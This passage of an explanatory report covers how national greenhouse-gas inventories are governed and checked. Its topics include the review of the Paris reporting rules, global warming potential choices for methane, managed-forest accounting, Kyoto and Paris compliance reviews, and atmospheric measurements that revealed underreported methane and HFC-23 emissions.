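The next planned opportunity is the review of the Paris reporting rules. In Decision 18/CMA.1, the parties asked SBSTA to carry out the first review, and update the rules as appropriate, no later than 2028. The parties can hold later reviews whenever they see fit. In May 2026, the experts who lead the review teams still listed the first review among planned activities, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026).

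In March 2026, C2ES pointed out that the decision gives no starting date, which makes COP33, in late 2028, the effective deadline. It urged the parties to start well before then. The review is supposed to draw on the experience of countries and reviewers, but the third round of reports is not due until the end of December 2028, so the review will rest mainly on the first two rounds. If the parties cannot agree, the present rules remain in use.

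Inventory methods may not get much attention in the review. C2ES suggests topics such as finance, adaptation, carbon markets and progress towards national targets, but not the *Refinement*. It also advises the parties to make targeted clarifications without reopening old political disputes, and a government could use the same argument to oppose a new edition. The CMA does not need the review to agree upon a later edition, because paragraph 20 allows it to do so at any session.

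If it does so at COP33, and the new tables and software take as long as they did after Glasgow, they would be ready by about the end of 2031. Paris reports are due in even years, so countries would first have to use the *Refinement* in the reports due in December 2032, 13 years after the Panel accepted it.

The methodology reports planned for 2027 would also need the CMA's agreement. The parties might need a different legal basis as well for most of the report on short-lived climate forcers, because Article 13.7(a) covers inventories of greenhouse gases, and black carbon and ammonia are not greenhouse gases.

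## Measurement choices that governments kept

The Guidelines tell compilers how to estimate the tonnes of each gas a country emits. The country's total also depends on how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a tonne of another gas counts as, and on how much of the carbon that forests absorb is attributed to human activity. Scientists supply evidence on both questions, but governments kept much of both decisions for themselves.

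### Converting methane into carbon dioxide

A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but it stays in the air for only about 12 years. Compilers put the two gases on one scale using global warming potential, which is the heating from one tonne of a gas over a set period divided by the heating from one tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period. The treaties use a period of 100 years.

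The IPCC updates these values in its assessments of climate science. *Rethinking methane from animal agriculture* lists the successive values for methane. The table applies them to the invented herd of a million dairy cows, which emits 117,000 tonnes of methane a year. It also includes the treaty decisions recorded in the UNFCCC's *Common metrics*.

| IPCC assessment | Value for methane | Herd's emissions (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Where the parties applied it |
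|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | 2.5 | Kyoto limits for 2008 to 2012 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | 2.7 | Nowhere |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 2.9 | Kyoto limits for 2013 to 2020 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | 3.3 | Reports under the Paris Agreement |

The cows emit the same amount of methane in every row, but the last figure is a third higher than the first. Part of the rise comes from better knowledge of methane and part from revised estimates for carbon dioxide, the reference gas, which Fuglestvedt (2014) called a "moving target" when presenting the Fifth Assessment's values to SBSTA. In the Third Assessment, for example, the IPCC lowered its estimate of the heating from a kilogram of carbon dioxide by 12 per cent, which raised the value of every gas compared with it.

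An update can also raise some countries' totals and lower others'. Between the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, the global warming potential of methane rose from 25 to 28, while that of nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soils, fell from 298 to 265. Each tonne of methane therefore counts for 3 tonnes more in a country's total, and each tonne of nitrous oxide for 33 tonnes less. Leaving other gases aside, the total rises if the country emits more than 11 tonnes of methane for every tonne of nitrous oxide, and falls if it emits less. A cattle-raising country and a grain-growing one may therefore want different editions.

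Governments choose both the edition and the period, and the period matters more. Methane's 20-year value in the Fifth Assessment is 84, according to the IPCC's *Lifetimes, Radiative Efficiencies and Metric Values* (2014), so the herd's emissions come to 9.8 million tonnes. The same table also gives the global temperature potential, which compares how much warmer the planet is at the end of the period. Methane's 100-year value on that measure is 4, which puts the herd's emissions at under half a million tonnes. Gillenwater and Benchimol point out in *Which methane GWP value do I use?* (2024) that the right period cannot be determined scientifically, because the choice depends on how people weigh near-term warming against the interests of later generations. The Paris rules allow countries to publish other measures alongside the 100-year total but not in place of it.

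The IPCC puts the uncertainty of methane's 100-year value at about 40 per cent either way, a range of roughly 17 to 39 that contains every value in the table above. The difference between 25 and 28 is small compared with that uncertainty, but a limit in tonnes needs a single number, and governments can only get one by agreeing on it.

As with inventory methods, a new value needs approval from both the IPCC and a treaty body, and it arrives late for the same reasons. For several years the two groups of countries used different values. Annex I Parties had to use 25 for methane from 2015, while the COP's 2002 instruction to developing countries still named the 1995 values. Identical herds could therefore count as 2.9 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in one country and 2.5 million in another. In 2022 the COP told all parties to use the Fifth Assessment's values by the end of 2024. UNFCCC's *Common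 metrics decision* keeps these values in force until the COP adopts another decision.

SBSTA will take the matter up again in 2027, and the COP is to consider an update by 2028. Adopting the Sixth Assessment's values would change methane's only slightly, to a basic value of 27.9. The Seventh Assessment's values will probably come too late for these talks, because the Panel has not yet set a timetable for that report.

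### The separate value for fossil methane

The Fifth Assessment's table has a second 100-year value for methane, 30, which applies to methane from fossil sources such as gas wells. Most methane eventually turns into carbon dioxide in the air. When a cow's methane does this, it only returns carbon that grass had recently taken out of the air. Methane from a gas well adds carbon that had been underground for millions of years, and the higher value includes the heating from that added carbon dioxide.

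In Katowice in 2018, the parties to the Paris Agreement required the 100-year global warming potential values "from the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report" without saying which of the report's methane values to use. In Glasgow in 2021, they named the exact table and excluded the value for fossil methane, because citing the whole report had proved too imprecise for a rule that needs one number.

The likely reason for the exclusion is double counting. When a power station burns gas, the compiler usually assumes that all the carbon in the fuel becomes carbon dioxide. But a little gas escapes unburnt, and the compiler also reports it as methane. Its carbon is already in the carbon dioxide figure, so a value of 30 would count that carbon twice. The IPCC warns of this in a note to the table. Its Fourth Assessment (IPCC, 2007) left the effect out of methane's value altogether because national inventories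 already included the carbon.

The argument is weaker for gas that leaks from a well or a pipeline, because no one burns it and estimates of combustion emissions leave out its carbon. Gillenwater and Benchimol therefore recommend the higher value for leaks. If a country's gas industry leaks 100,000 tonnes of methane a year, the exclusion lowers the total for those leaks from 3.0 to 2.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

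The Paris rules partly fix this by letting a country estimate the carbon dioxide that forms from its methane in the air, as long as it shows its national total both with and without this amount. A tonne of methane can form up to 2.75 (44/16) tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the leaking gas industry would add at most 275,000 tonnes. But the estimate is voluntary, and countries with large leaks have especially little reason to make it.

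### Which forests count

Countries may subtract only the carbon dioxide that their forests absorb because of human activity. Planting and felling trees are direct human effects. People also make trees grow faster indirectly, by adding carbon dioxide and nitrogen to the air and by lengthening the growing season. A forester who measures trunks every few years can tell how much wood a forest has gained, but not how much of it grew because of the extra carbon dioxide.

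The Guidelines avoid the problem with a rule called the managed land proxy. Countries count all emissions and removals on managed land as human-caused and leave out all other land. Land is managed if people have intervened so that it serves production, ecological or social purposes, and the definition covers conservation and fire protection.

Each government decides which of its land fits this description. Some large forested countries class nearly all their land as managed and others leave out vast areas, according to LMU Munich's summary of its research, *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (2025). Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has 20 million hectares of remote forest that absorb one tonne per hectare. If the government leaves the forest out, it reports 100 million tonnes. If it classes the forest as managed because rangers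 put out fires there, it reports 80 million, although the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is the same.

### Reporting and accounting

Under the managed land rule, emissions from a wildfire in a managed forest count as human-caused even if lightning started the fire. One summer of severe fires can therefore hide years of emissions cuts in the rest of the economy. The 2019 *Refinement* added a method for separating emissions caused by natural disturbances, mainly fires, from the rest of the land total.

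In the Kyoto plenary, Canada and Australia welcomed the method, saying it would help countries with large disturbances see what was driving their emissions. Russia said that separating natural from human effects was extremely complicated, if not impossible, and could lead to false conclusions. The United States feared that each country would define a natural disturbance in its own way, which could create loopholes.

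According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the responsible author replied that the method was voluntary and that countries would still report their full national totals. The author added that the method was for estimation, not accounting, which would depend on decisions under the climate convention. Russia answered that reporting forms the basis for accounting, so nobody could ignore the connection. Delegates kept the method, but only as an additional reporting option, and changed the Overview Chapter to make clear that countries need to report national totals.

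A country reports its emissions by publishing an estimate of the greenhouse gases it emitted and removed, and accounts for them by applying the rules that determine which of those tonnes count towards its target. The Kyoto Protocol, reprinted in UNFCCC's *Reporting, accounting and review requirements relating to the second commitment period*, separates reporting from accounting. It required countries to count only forests planted or cleared since 1990 towards their limits, and let the treaty body decide which other activities to add.

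Accounting rules of this kind can greatly change how much a country is allowed to emit. The protocol required countries where land use and forestry were a net source of emissions in 1990 to include emissions from land-use change in their 1990 figure. Suppose a country's target was 95% of its 1990 emissions, and that year it emitted 100 million tonnes from industry, transport and farming and another 20 million from clearing forest. Its allowance for five years would be 0.95 × 120 × 5 = 570 million tonnes, compared with 475 million without the rule. If it then stopped clearing forest and changed nothing else, it would emit 500 million tonnes over the five years, 70 million less than its allowance.

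The author in Kyoto was right that an IPCC report cannot formally change anyone's target, but Russia was right that IPCC methods can affect targets in practice, especially under the Paris Agreement, where countries largely choose their own accounting approach. A government that wants to leave fires out of its target needs an estimate of what the fires emitted, and that estimate is easier to defend if it uses an IPCC method.

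Suppose a country's forests normally absorb 10 million tonnes a year, until a fire releases 40 million. The country has to report net emissions of 30 million tonnes for that year, but in judging its own target, it could leave out the fire and claim the usual 10 million. Over the following decades, the burnt forest grows back and absorbs the 40 million tonnes again. If the government left out the fire but counted the regrowth, it would claim a removal of 40 million tonnes when the forest had only returned to its earlier state. Under the Paris rules, a country is asked to describe how it treats both the emissions and the later removals, but it chooses the treatment itself.

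### The gap between inventories and global models

The scientists who calculate how fast the world must cut emissions define human-caused removals more narrowly than governments do. Their models count direct effects, such as those of felling and replanting, as human-caused and treat the extra plant growth from added carbon dioxide as natural. They also count removals over a much smaller area, because they include only land where those direct effects occur.

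In a report on an expert meeting, the IPCC (2024) put the difference at 6 to 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 15 per cent of global emissions. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), which uses the modellers' definition, estimates that changes in land use emitted about 4.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Subtracting 6 to 7 billion tonnes from that figure gives a net removal of roughly 2 billion tonnes under the other definition.

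Earlier estimates of the gap were smaller. The abstract of a study posted by Sanz (2018) put it at about 4 billion tonnes and attributed 3.2 billion of this to the difference in definitions. *Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways* (Grassi et al., 2021) put it at about 5.5 billion tonnes. Definitions therefore explain most of the gap, but perhaps not all.

National inventories and the models count the same removals in different categories, so neither is wrong. But comparing an inventory with a goal that comes from the models, such as net zero, can mislead. Suppose a country emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and its managed forests absorb 50 million, of which 40 million is due to indirect effects. Its inventory shows net zero, but under the modellers' definition its net emissions are 40 million tonnes. According to the IPCC's report, net zero stops the warming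 from carbon dioxide only if removals exclude the indirect effects. The country could therefore meet its goal in its inventory while still adding to the warming.

Grassi and colleagues proposed a "Rosetta stone", an adjustment that translates the models' results into the inventories' terms. The 111 experts at the IPCC meeting also favoured adjusting the models' results rather than the inventories. Inventories rest on observations that cannot separate direct from indirect effects, and they follow rules that all countries have agreed. But modellers can recalculate their results to include the indirect effects on managed land. Some participants wanted assurance that the meeting would not lead to changes in the reporting guidance. The scientists are adapting their figures to the governments' definition, although the meeting's report recommends publishing both versions.

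The translation makes the global goals look harder to meet. It reduces the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit for a given level of warming, because some of the absorption that the models treated as natural now counts as human effort. Carbon Brief's *Why resolving how land emissions are counted is critical* puts the gap at 4 to 7 billion tonnes. In a *Nature* study by the same researchers, the translated pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C reach net zero carbon dioxide one to five years earlier than the originals.

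Modellers still need to know which land each country classes as managed, but countries are not required to provide maps of it. A single correction also would not suit every country, because inventories include the indirect effects to different degrees. Countries that use tier 1 defaults probably miss some of the extra growth, and Canada and Australia include only part of it.

The IPCC expected the first results in its next assessment and in the second global stocktake, but the assessment has no agreed timetable and may be finished too late for the stocktake. One participant in Ispra said "we should have done this meeting 15 years ago", although the IPCC had held an expert meeting on the managed land rule in 2009.

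### How a target survives a change of method

Kyoto protected its targets by fixing each country's allowance once, in tonnes, for the whole period. New warming potentials and revised methods applied only to later targets. Fixing the allowance also made it easier for countries to sell part of it to each other, because a later recalculation couldn't change how much the seller owned.

The protocol fixed the IPCC's methods but not each country's own data. If the country with the leaking pipelines found the leaks through its own measurements after its allowance was final, it would still be in breach.

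Under the Paris Agreement, many countries promise a percentage cut from a base year, so their targets in tonnes change when they recalculate that year's emissions. This removes most of the distortion caused by changes in accounting methods, but some remains, for example when methane's global warming potential changes.

A country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in its base year, including 25 million from methane at a value of 25, and promises to cut its total by 20 per cent. In the target year it emits exactly 80 million and meets the promise. Then the parties raise methane's value to 28. The base year becomes 103 million tonnes and the target 82.4 million. Whether the country still meets it depends on how much of its cut came from methane (figures in millions of tonnes):

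| Methane in target year, old value | Total in target year, new value | Against the recalculated target of 82.4 | Against a fixed ceiling of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (no cut) | 83.0 | Misses by 0.6 | Misses by 3.0 |
| 20 (cut by a fifth) | 82.4 | Meets exactly | Misses by 2.4 |
| 12.5 (cut by half) | 81.5 | Beats by 0.9 | Misses by 1.5 |

If a country promises to cut emissions by a fraction *r*, and a new method adds *a* tonnes to the base year and *b* tonnes to the target year, the country gains (1 − *r*)*a* − *b* tonnes of room to emit. An upward revision therefore tightens a percentage target if emissions from the revised source have fallen by less than the promised cut, and loosens it if they have fallen by more. Under a fixed ceiling, the country loses *b* tonnes of room. A downward revision, such as the one for nitrous oxide, has the opposite effects.

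Classing more forest as managed can loosen a target in the same way. Suppose the same country does this, before any change to methane's value, and does nothing else to the forest. If the forest absorbed 10 million tonnes in both the base year and the target year, base-year emissions fall to 90 million, the target to 72 million and target-year emissions to 70 million, which leaves 2 million to spare. If the forest absorbed only 5 million in the base year, and 10 million in the target year because extra carbon dioxide sped up its growth, the target is 76 million and the country has 6 million to spare.

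The UNFCCC rules for Paris reports rely mainly on disclosure to limit such effects. A country must explain any recalculation and its effect on the trend. It must also describe the guidelines and warming potentials behind its target, and show how its current method is consistent with the one it used when it announced the target. In the first report that covers the target year, the country itself assesses whether it met the target. A Kyoto country knew its allowance in tonnes before the period ended, but a Paris country with a percentage target may not know its final figure until it writes that report.

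## How reported figures are checked

Each government compiles its own national inventory, so other governments need a way to check the result. An inventory can be wrong for three reasons, which the invented herd of a million dairy cows can illustrate:

- The method is wrong. The compiler follows the Guidelines and uses the default of 117 kilograms of methane per cow, which is out of date. The estimate is too low, although nobody has broken a rule.
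- The compiler applies the method wrongly, for example by counting heifers as dairy cows.
- The input data are false. The statistics office reports 800,000 cows instead of a million, by mistake or on purpose. The compiler does everything correctly, and the estimate is 23,400 tonnes too low.

Reviewers can find a misapplied method by reading the report, because the compiler has to explain each choice. Errors in the method itself and false data are much harder to find on paper. To find them, someone usually has to compare the reported figures with an independent measurement.

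### Review under the Kyoto Protocol

Each year, expert teams reviewed the inventory of every country with a Kyoto limit. When a team found a problem, it first told the government, which had up to six weeks to correct the figure or defend it. If the problem remained, the team could replace the figure with its own. This was called an adjustment under Article 5.2, the clause that fixed the IPCC's methods.

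The team recalculated the estimate with an IPCC method, then adjusted it by a safety margin, always to the country's disadvantage. It lowered estimates for the base year, which reduced the country's allowance, and raised estimates for the years under the limit. Suppose the invented country had used the African default of 46 kilograms without giving a reason and reported 46,000 tonnes of methane. The team would restore the figure of 117 kilograms, giving 117,000 tonnes. With a 10 per cent margin, it would record 128,700 tonnes for a year under the limit, or 105,300 tonnes for the base year. The real margins were larger for more uncertain sources.

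A government could avoid the margin by correcting its own figure in time, which gave it a reason to cooperate. If adjustments raised a country's total by more than 7 per cent in a single year, the country could also lose the right to trade emissions allowances.

Reviewers could also refer an unresolved problem to the protocol's Compliance Committee. Its enforcement branch had ten members: one from each of the five UN regions, one from the small island states, two from Annex I Parties and two from other countries. The branch could decide by a three-quarters majority that included most of the Annex I members and most of the others. A single government therefore could not block a decision, whereas it can in the Panel or the treaty bodies.

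The branch could declare a country in breach, demand a plan to correct the breach and suspend the country's trading rights. A country that exceeded its limit also had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every excess tonne.

### Greece, Croatia and Ukraine

Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*, reviewers doubted its national system, meaning the institutions and staff that produce the inventory. They did not accuse Greece of understating its emissions. The unresolved problems were the system's institutional arrangements, the competence of its staff and its ability to deliver on time.

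The enforcement branch made a preliminary finding on 6 March 2008. Greece sent a further written submission, but the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) confirmed the finding on 17 April. Greece then reorganised the work, and the branch restored Greece's rights on 13 November.

Croatia's case was about whether a COP decision under the climate convention also applied to the Kyoto Protocol. In 2006 the COP allowed Croatia, which had been part of Yugoslavia in 1990, to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions. Croatia used the higher figure to calculate its Kyoto allowance, which added 0.95 × 3.5 × 5 ≈ 16.6 million tonnes. The enforcement branch ruled that the decision did not apply to the protocol. Croatia appealed to the treaty body, then withdrew the appeal in 2011 and gave up the extra tonnes.

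| Country | Problem | Trading rights suspended | Trading rights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system | April 2008 | November 2008 |
| Croatia | Size of allowance | November 2009 | February 2012 |
| Ukraine | National system | October 2011 | March 2012 |

Bulgaria, Romania and Lithuania also lost their rights for a time because of faults in their national systems. Reviewers had questioned Canada's national registry, the electronic account in which a country holds its allowances, but Canada avoided a finding because the registry was working by the time the branch considered the case in June 2008. The committee's annual report, UNFCCC (2008), includes the documents from both the Greek and Canadian cases.

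These cases suggest that the procedure worked well against administrative faults. The branch could say exactly what was missing, and governments that wanted to trade fixed the problem, in Greece and Ukraine within about seven months. But the penalty mattered only to a country that wanted to trade and intended to stay in the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could apply the 1.3-tonne rule to it.

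### Review under the Paris Agreement

Paris reviewers can neither adjust a figure nor send a country to a body that can suspend its rights, so the number a government reports remains the official number. The UNFCCC's Paris rules also bar reviewers from making political judgments or assessing whether a country's target or domestic policies are adequate.

Reviewers also may not question a developing country's claim that it needs flexibility. The country decides this for itself, but it must name the rule it cannot fully meet, explain the constraint and estimate when it will improve. If a ministry used the lower threshold for key categories, for example, reviewers could check the arithmetic, but they could not ask whether the ministry was able to use the full threshold or whether its date for improvement was realistic.

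Governments chose these restrictions because many developing countries had never submitted to regular international review, and a review that threatened penalties might have kept them out of a common system. The drawback is that a country with enough capacity can also claim flexibility, and reviewers are not allowed to object.

A review can take one of four forms:

1. In an in-country review, the team visits the country, with its consent. This is the normal form for a country's first report, but developing countries that need flexibility may choose a centralised review.
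2. In a centralised review, the team meets in one place and may examine several countries.
3. In a desk review, the experts work from their own countries.
4. In a simplified review, the secretariat checks an inventory that arrives in a year when no full report is due.

Each review team has two leaders, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and the same team may not review a country twice in a row. The team sends the government its first questions at least four weeks before the review week. By the end of that week, it gives the government a draft list of improvements. The list contains "recommendations" where the country has not met a rule that uses the word "shall", and "encouragements" where it has not met a weaker rule. The government comments on the draft report, and the team should finish within a year of starting. The secretariat then publishes the report.

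Simplified reviews rely partly on the implied emission factor, which is reported emissions divided by activity data. If the invented country reported 46,000 tonnes of methane from a million cows, its implied factor of 46 kilograms per cow would stand out beside its neighbours' figures. In May 2026 the lead reviewers asked the secretariat to include in its reports the ranges it uses for this comparison, according to their conclusions published by the UNFCCC.

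However, the implied factor cannot reveal a false count. If the statistics office understated the herd as 800,000 and the compiler used the default factor, the implied factor would still be exactly 117 kilograms, and the inventory would look correct.

### The first round of Paris reviews

In February 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the secretariat counted 129 first reports, 87 of them from developing countries (Jigme 2026, *Transparency Outlook*). By 17 November 2026 the total was 140, and reviewers had completed 112 reviews, according to the unadopted draft decision that the UNFCCC published during the Antalya conference.

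Reviews have been fairly quick. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026) reports that teams completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, with more than 300 experts. They completed another 62 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. But 28 first reports still had no finished review when the second round was about to begin, and the lead reviewers noted that the secretariat's plans for 2027 depend on extra money.

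After the review, a country answers written questions from other governments and takes part in a public discussion of its progress. Eighty countries had done so by mid-November.

Most of the countries with no report may delay because they are least developed countries or small island states. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports that 105 countries had met their mandatory reporting duties by July 2026 and 14 had not.

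This committee is the Paris successor to Kyoto's, but it describes itself as non-adversarial and non-punitive. It writes to governments whose reports are late and offers to consult with them. Thirteen overdue reports arrived between October 2025 and its next meeting in March 2026. The letters may have helped, though some of those governments were probably close to finishing anyway. The committee may also consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reports, but only if that country consents. In May 2026 it was still working with the lead reviewers to define that phrase.

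The reports have many gaps. UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025), which covers reports submitted by April 2025, found that countries often left out gases or sources, especially in industry and land use. Many still used tier 1 methods because they lacked emission factors of their own or detailed activity data. Developing countries gave no date for improvement in nearly half of the cases where they used flexibility, although the rules require one.

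Reviewers mostly find small faults. The Transparency Partnership's *Technical Expert Review* (2026), a presentation for a workshop in Bangkok, describes many minor inconsistencies. It also notes that some countries cannot follow a recommendation because they lack the data or the money. In those cases, a second review will repeat the recommendation.

### When the United States stopped reporting

Annex I Parties must also submit an inventory under the convention by 15 April each year. The United States missed the deadline in 2025, apparently for the first time, according to E&E News' *Trump admin silent as UN deadline passes for reporting GHG emissions*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which compiles the American inventory, had done most of the work but did not publish it. CBS News reported that the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, requested the records under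 freedom of information law.

EPA gave the U.S. greenhouse gas inventory to the Environmental Defense Fund, which posted it online, according to the group's *EPA Releases U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory in Response to EDF FOIA Request*. The United States had not submitted the inventory under the treaty, but no treaty body imposed a penalty. The convention has no compliance committee like the Kyoto Protocol's, and the United States was already leaving the Paris Agreement. It must still report until its withdrawal from the convention takes effect.

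After EPA stopped tracking emissions, the University of Maryland published an inventory on 15 April 2026 and found that American emissions had hardly changed from the year before (Chemnick 2026, *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*). The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) notes that the university used the same methods and data as EPA had.

The university could do this because the methods are public and anyone can apply them. But the data come partly from reports that thousands of American plants must send to EPA each year. In September 2025 EPA proposed permanently ending this duty for 46 categories of source. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026).

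EPA proposed suspending reports from most of the oil and gas industry until the reports for 2034, and permanently ending reports from companies that distribute gas. If EPA carries out these plans, outside compilers will have to replace measured or calculated plant data with older averages. The United States' withdrawal from the IPCC has no such direct effect, because the Guidelines remain public.

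### Working back from the air to the emissions

Measurements of the air can test whether the official method gives accurate emissions figures. Instruments on towers, aircraft and satellites record how much of a gas the air contains, and inverse modelling estimates the emissions that would explain these readings. Reviews and university inventories can't test the method this way because they start from the same method and data.

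For a long-lived industrial gas, the global calculation is simple:

emissions in a year = increase in the amount in the air + amount that broke down

Suppose the air holds 400,000 tonnes of a gas in January and 414,000 tonnes a year later, and that about 0.4 per cent of it, or 1,600 tonnes, breaks down in that time. The world's factories must have emitted 15,600 tonnes. If they reported a total of 3,000 tonnes, their reports are wrong or incomplete.

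Finding out which country emitted the gas is harder. Modellers divide the map into squares and start with a first guess for each, usually from an inventory. A weather model then calculates how much a tonne from each square would add to the concentration at each instrument. The modellers subtract the gas that would have been in the air anyway and adjust their guesses until the calculated concentrations fit the measured ones.

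They do not simply discard the first guess, because the measurements have errors too. For a single source, the best estimate *x* is the value that minimises

(*x* − *g*)²/*a*² + (*x* − *m*)²/*b*²

where *g* is the first guess, *a* is its error, *m* is the emission that the measurements alone point to, and *b* is the error of that figure. The solution is an average that gives more weight to whichever is more certain:

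*x* = (*g*/*a*² + *m*/*b*²) ÷ (1/*a*² + 1/*b*²)

Suppose the inventory gives 8 million tonnes with an error of 2 million, and the measurements indicate 13 million with an error of 1 million. Weighting each figure by the inverse square of its error gives (8/4 + 13/1) ÷ (1/4 + 1) = 12 million. If the measurements are sparse and their error is 4 million, the result is only 9 million, which is close to the inventory even though the measurements indicate a much higher figure. Agreement between an inversion and an inventory is therefore good evidence only where there are plenty of measurements.

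### Methane from American oil and gas

Scientists have tested the American methane estimates more thoroughly than most. *Observation-derived 2010–2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities from US oil and gas fields tied to activity metrics* (Lu, Jacob and colleagues, 2023) used ten years of satellite and surface measurements in an inversion covering North America. It estimated that the American oil and gas industry emitted an average of 14.8 million tonnes of methane a year, with a range of 12.4 to 16.5 million. The average was 70 per cent more than EPA had reported. Emissions fell from 3.7 to 2.5 per cent of gas production over the decade.

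*High-resolution US methane emissions inferred from an inversion of 2019 TROPOMI satellite data* (Nesser, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller gap. It used data from a newer satellite with far denser coverage and estimated that oil and gas emitted 10.4 million tonnes of methane in 2019, about 12 per cent above EPA's figure. The largest discrepancy was for landfills, at 51 per cent.

Both studies put the industry's emissions above the official figure, but their ranges do not overlap. They covered different periods, used different instruments and compared their results with different editions of the inventory. An inversion can also assign methane to the wrong category where wells, cattle and landfills lie close together. A treaty body could use such results to decide which estimates to examine first, but would have trouble using them to set a country's official total.

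Measurements near the ground help to explain the gap. *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) combined measurements at individual facilities and checked the totals against aircraft measurements over regions that produce about 30 per cent of American gas. It estimated that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 per cent more than EPA's figure, and suggested that the official methods miss emissions from equipment that is not working normally.

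*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin and colleagues, 2024) reports on aircraft surveys of six regions. Fewer than 2 per cent of well sites released more than half of the methane from well sites. Methane losses ranged from 0.75 per cent of gas production in one region to 9.63 per cent in another.

A small sample used to set an emission factor easily misses the few sites that leak far more than the rest. Suppose 990 of 1,000 wells leak one tonne a year and the other ten leak 500 tonnes each. The true total is 5,990 tonnes a year. A researcher who measures 30 wells at random has a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) of finding none of the ten, and would then estimate a total of 1,000 tonnes. The error would come entirely from the emission factor, because the well count and the multiplication are correct.

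### HFC-23 and the reports of its destruction

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. In Paris Agreement reports, one tonne counts as 12,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can capture and destroy it. China and India, which together made three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, began programmes to do so in 2015.

Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. They then worked out actual emissions from measurements at remote stations around the world, using essentially the global calculation above. Emissions had risen, reaching a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018, equivalent to about 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

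The global total could not show where the extra gas came from. *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park and colleagues, 2023) uses measurements from Gosan, a station on the South Korean island of Jeju that often receives air from China. It estimates that emissions from eastern China rose from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 tonnes in 2019, while China was reporting large reductions. Eastern China accounted for 47 per cent of the global discrepancy between 2015 and 2019.

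Park and colleagues thought the gas probably came from known factories rather than secret ones, and suspected that the destruction equipment worked badly or that someone had miscalculated the reductions. Their measurements cannot show whether a wrong figure was an honest mistake or a false report, which only someone with access to the factories and their records could determine.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned production of the ozone-damaging gas CFC-11 worldwide from 2010, with minor exceptions. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) found that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal ones, and measurements showed that emissions had returned to about their earlier level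 by 2019. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, though the treaty's reporting system had missed the problem for years.

### Limits of atmospheric checks

Industrial gases are the easiest to check against atmospheric measurements, because they have almost no natural sources. Carbon dioxide is the hardest, since plants and soils exchange far more of it with the air than people emit, so a change in emissions from a country's fuel use is difficult to detect. Even an accurate measurement over forests would not match an inventory, because governments and modellers define human-caused removals differently.

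The Paris rules do not require countries to compare their inventories with atmospheric measurements. The United Kingdom and Switzerland do so voluntarily and publish the results with their inventories. Many developing countries have no suitable instruments, so requiring the comparison would at first test rich countries more strictly than poor ones.

Even the existing measurements are at risk. In Antalya, SBSTA negotiators drafted a text expressing concern about threats to long-term observation networks and declining support for them (UNFCCC, *Research and systematic observation*, draft of 13 November 2026). An inversion needs many years of comparable readings, and later spending cannot fill a gap in the record.

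### What expert authors can correct

Expert authors can correct a wrong method if researchers have measured the source well enough. They can replace an emission factor, split a source into normal and faulty equipment, or require a count of large leaks. In 2024 EPA similarly told oil and gas companies to report large abnormal releases, though it later proposed suspending those reports. The IPCC's authors could do the same for countries that rely on defaults. They refused to remove the oil and gas guidance in Kyoto in 2019, and this kept newer methods available. But a correction reaches an inventory only if a treaty body adopts it or the country chooses to use it.

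For a misapplied method, authors can do less. Clear instructions, worked examples and free software prevent some mistakes, and the tier 2 worksheets in the IPCC's program are an example. UNFCCC's *Problems, constraints, lessons learned and capacity-building needs in preparing national communications* (2026) indicates how much remains. It covers the latest reports of 157 developing countries, 149 of which described difficulties with their inventories. These are the main kinds, as shares of all the inventory difficulties that countries reported:

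| Difficulty | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Data, including their quality and collection | 45 |
| Methods and tools | 38 |
| of which skill in applying guidelines and tools | 17 |
| of which lack of practical guidance, tools or methods | 7 |
| Institutions, such as unclear duties or poor coordination | 16 |

Only the problems in the 7 per cent are clearly for whoever writes the method to fix. The others call for statistics, trained staff and ministries that share information. The figures count the problems that governments chose to mention, so they give little information about mistakes that governments have not noticed or would rather not admit.

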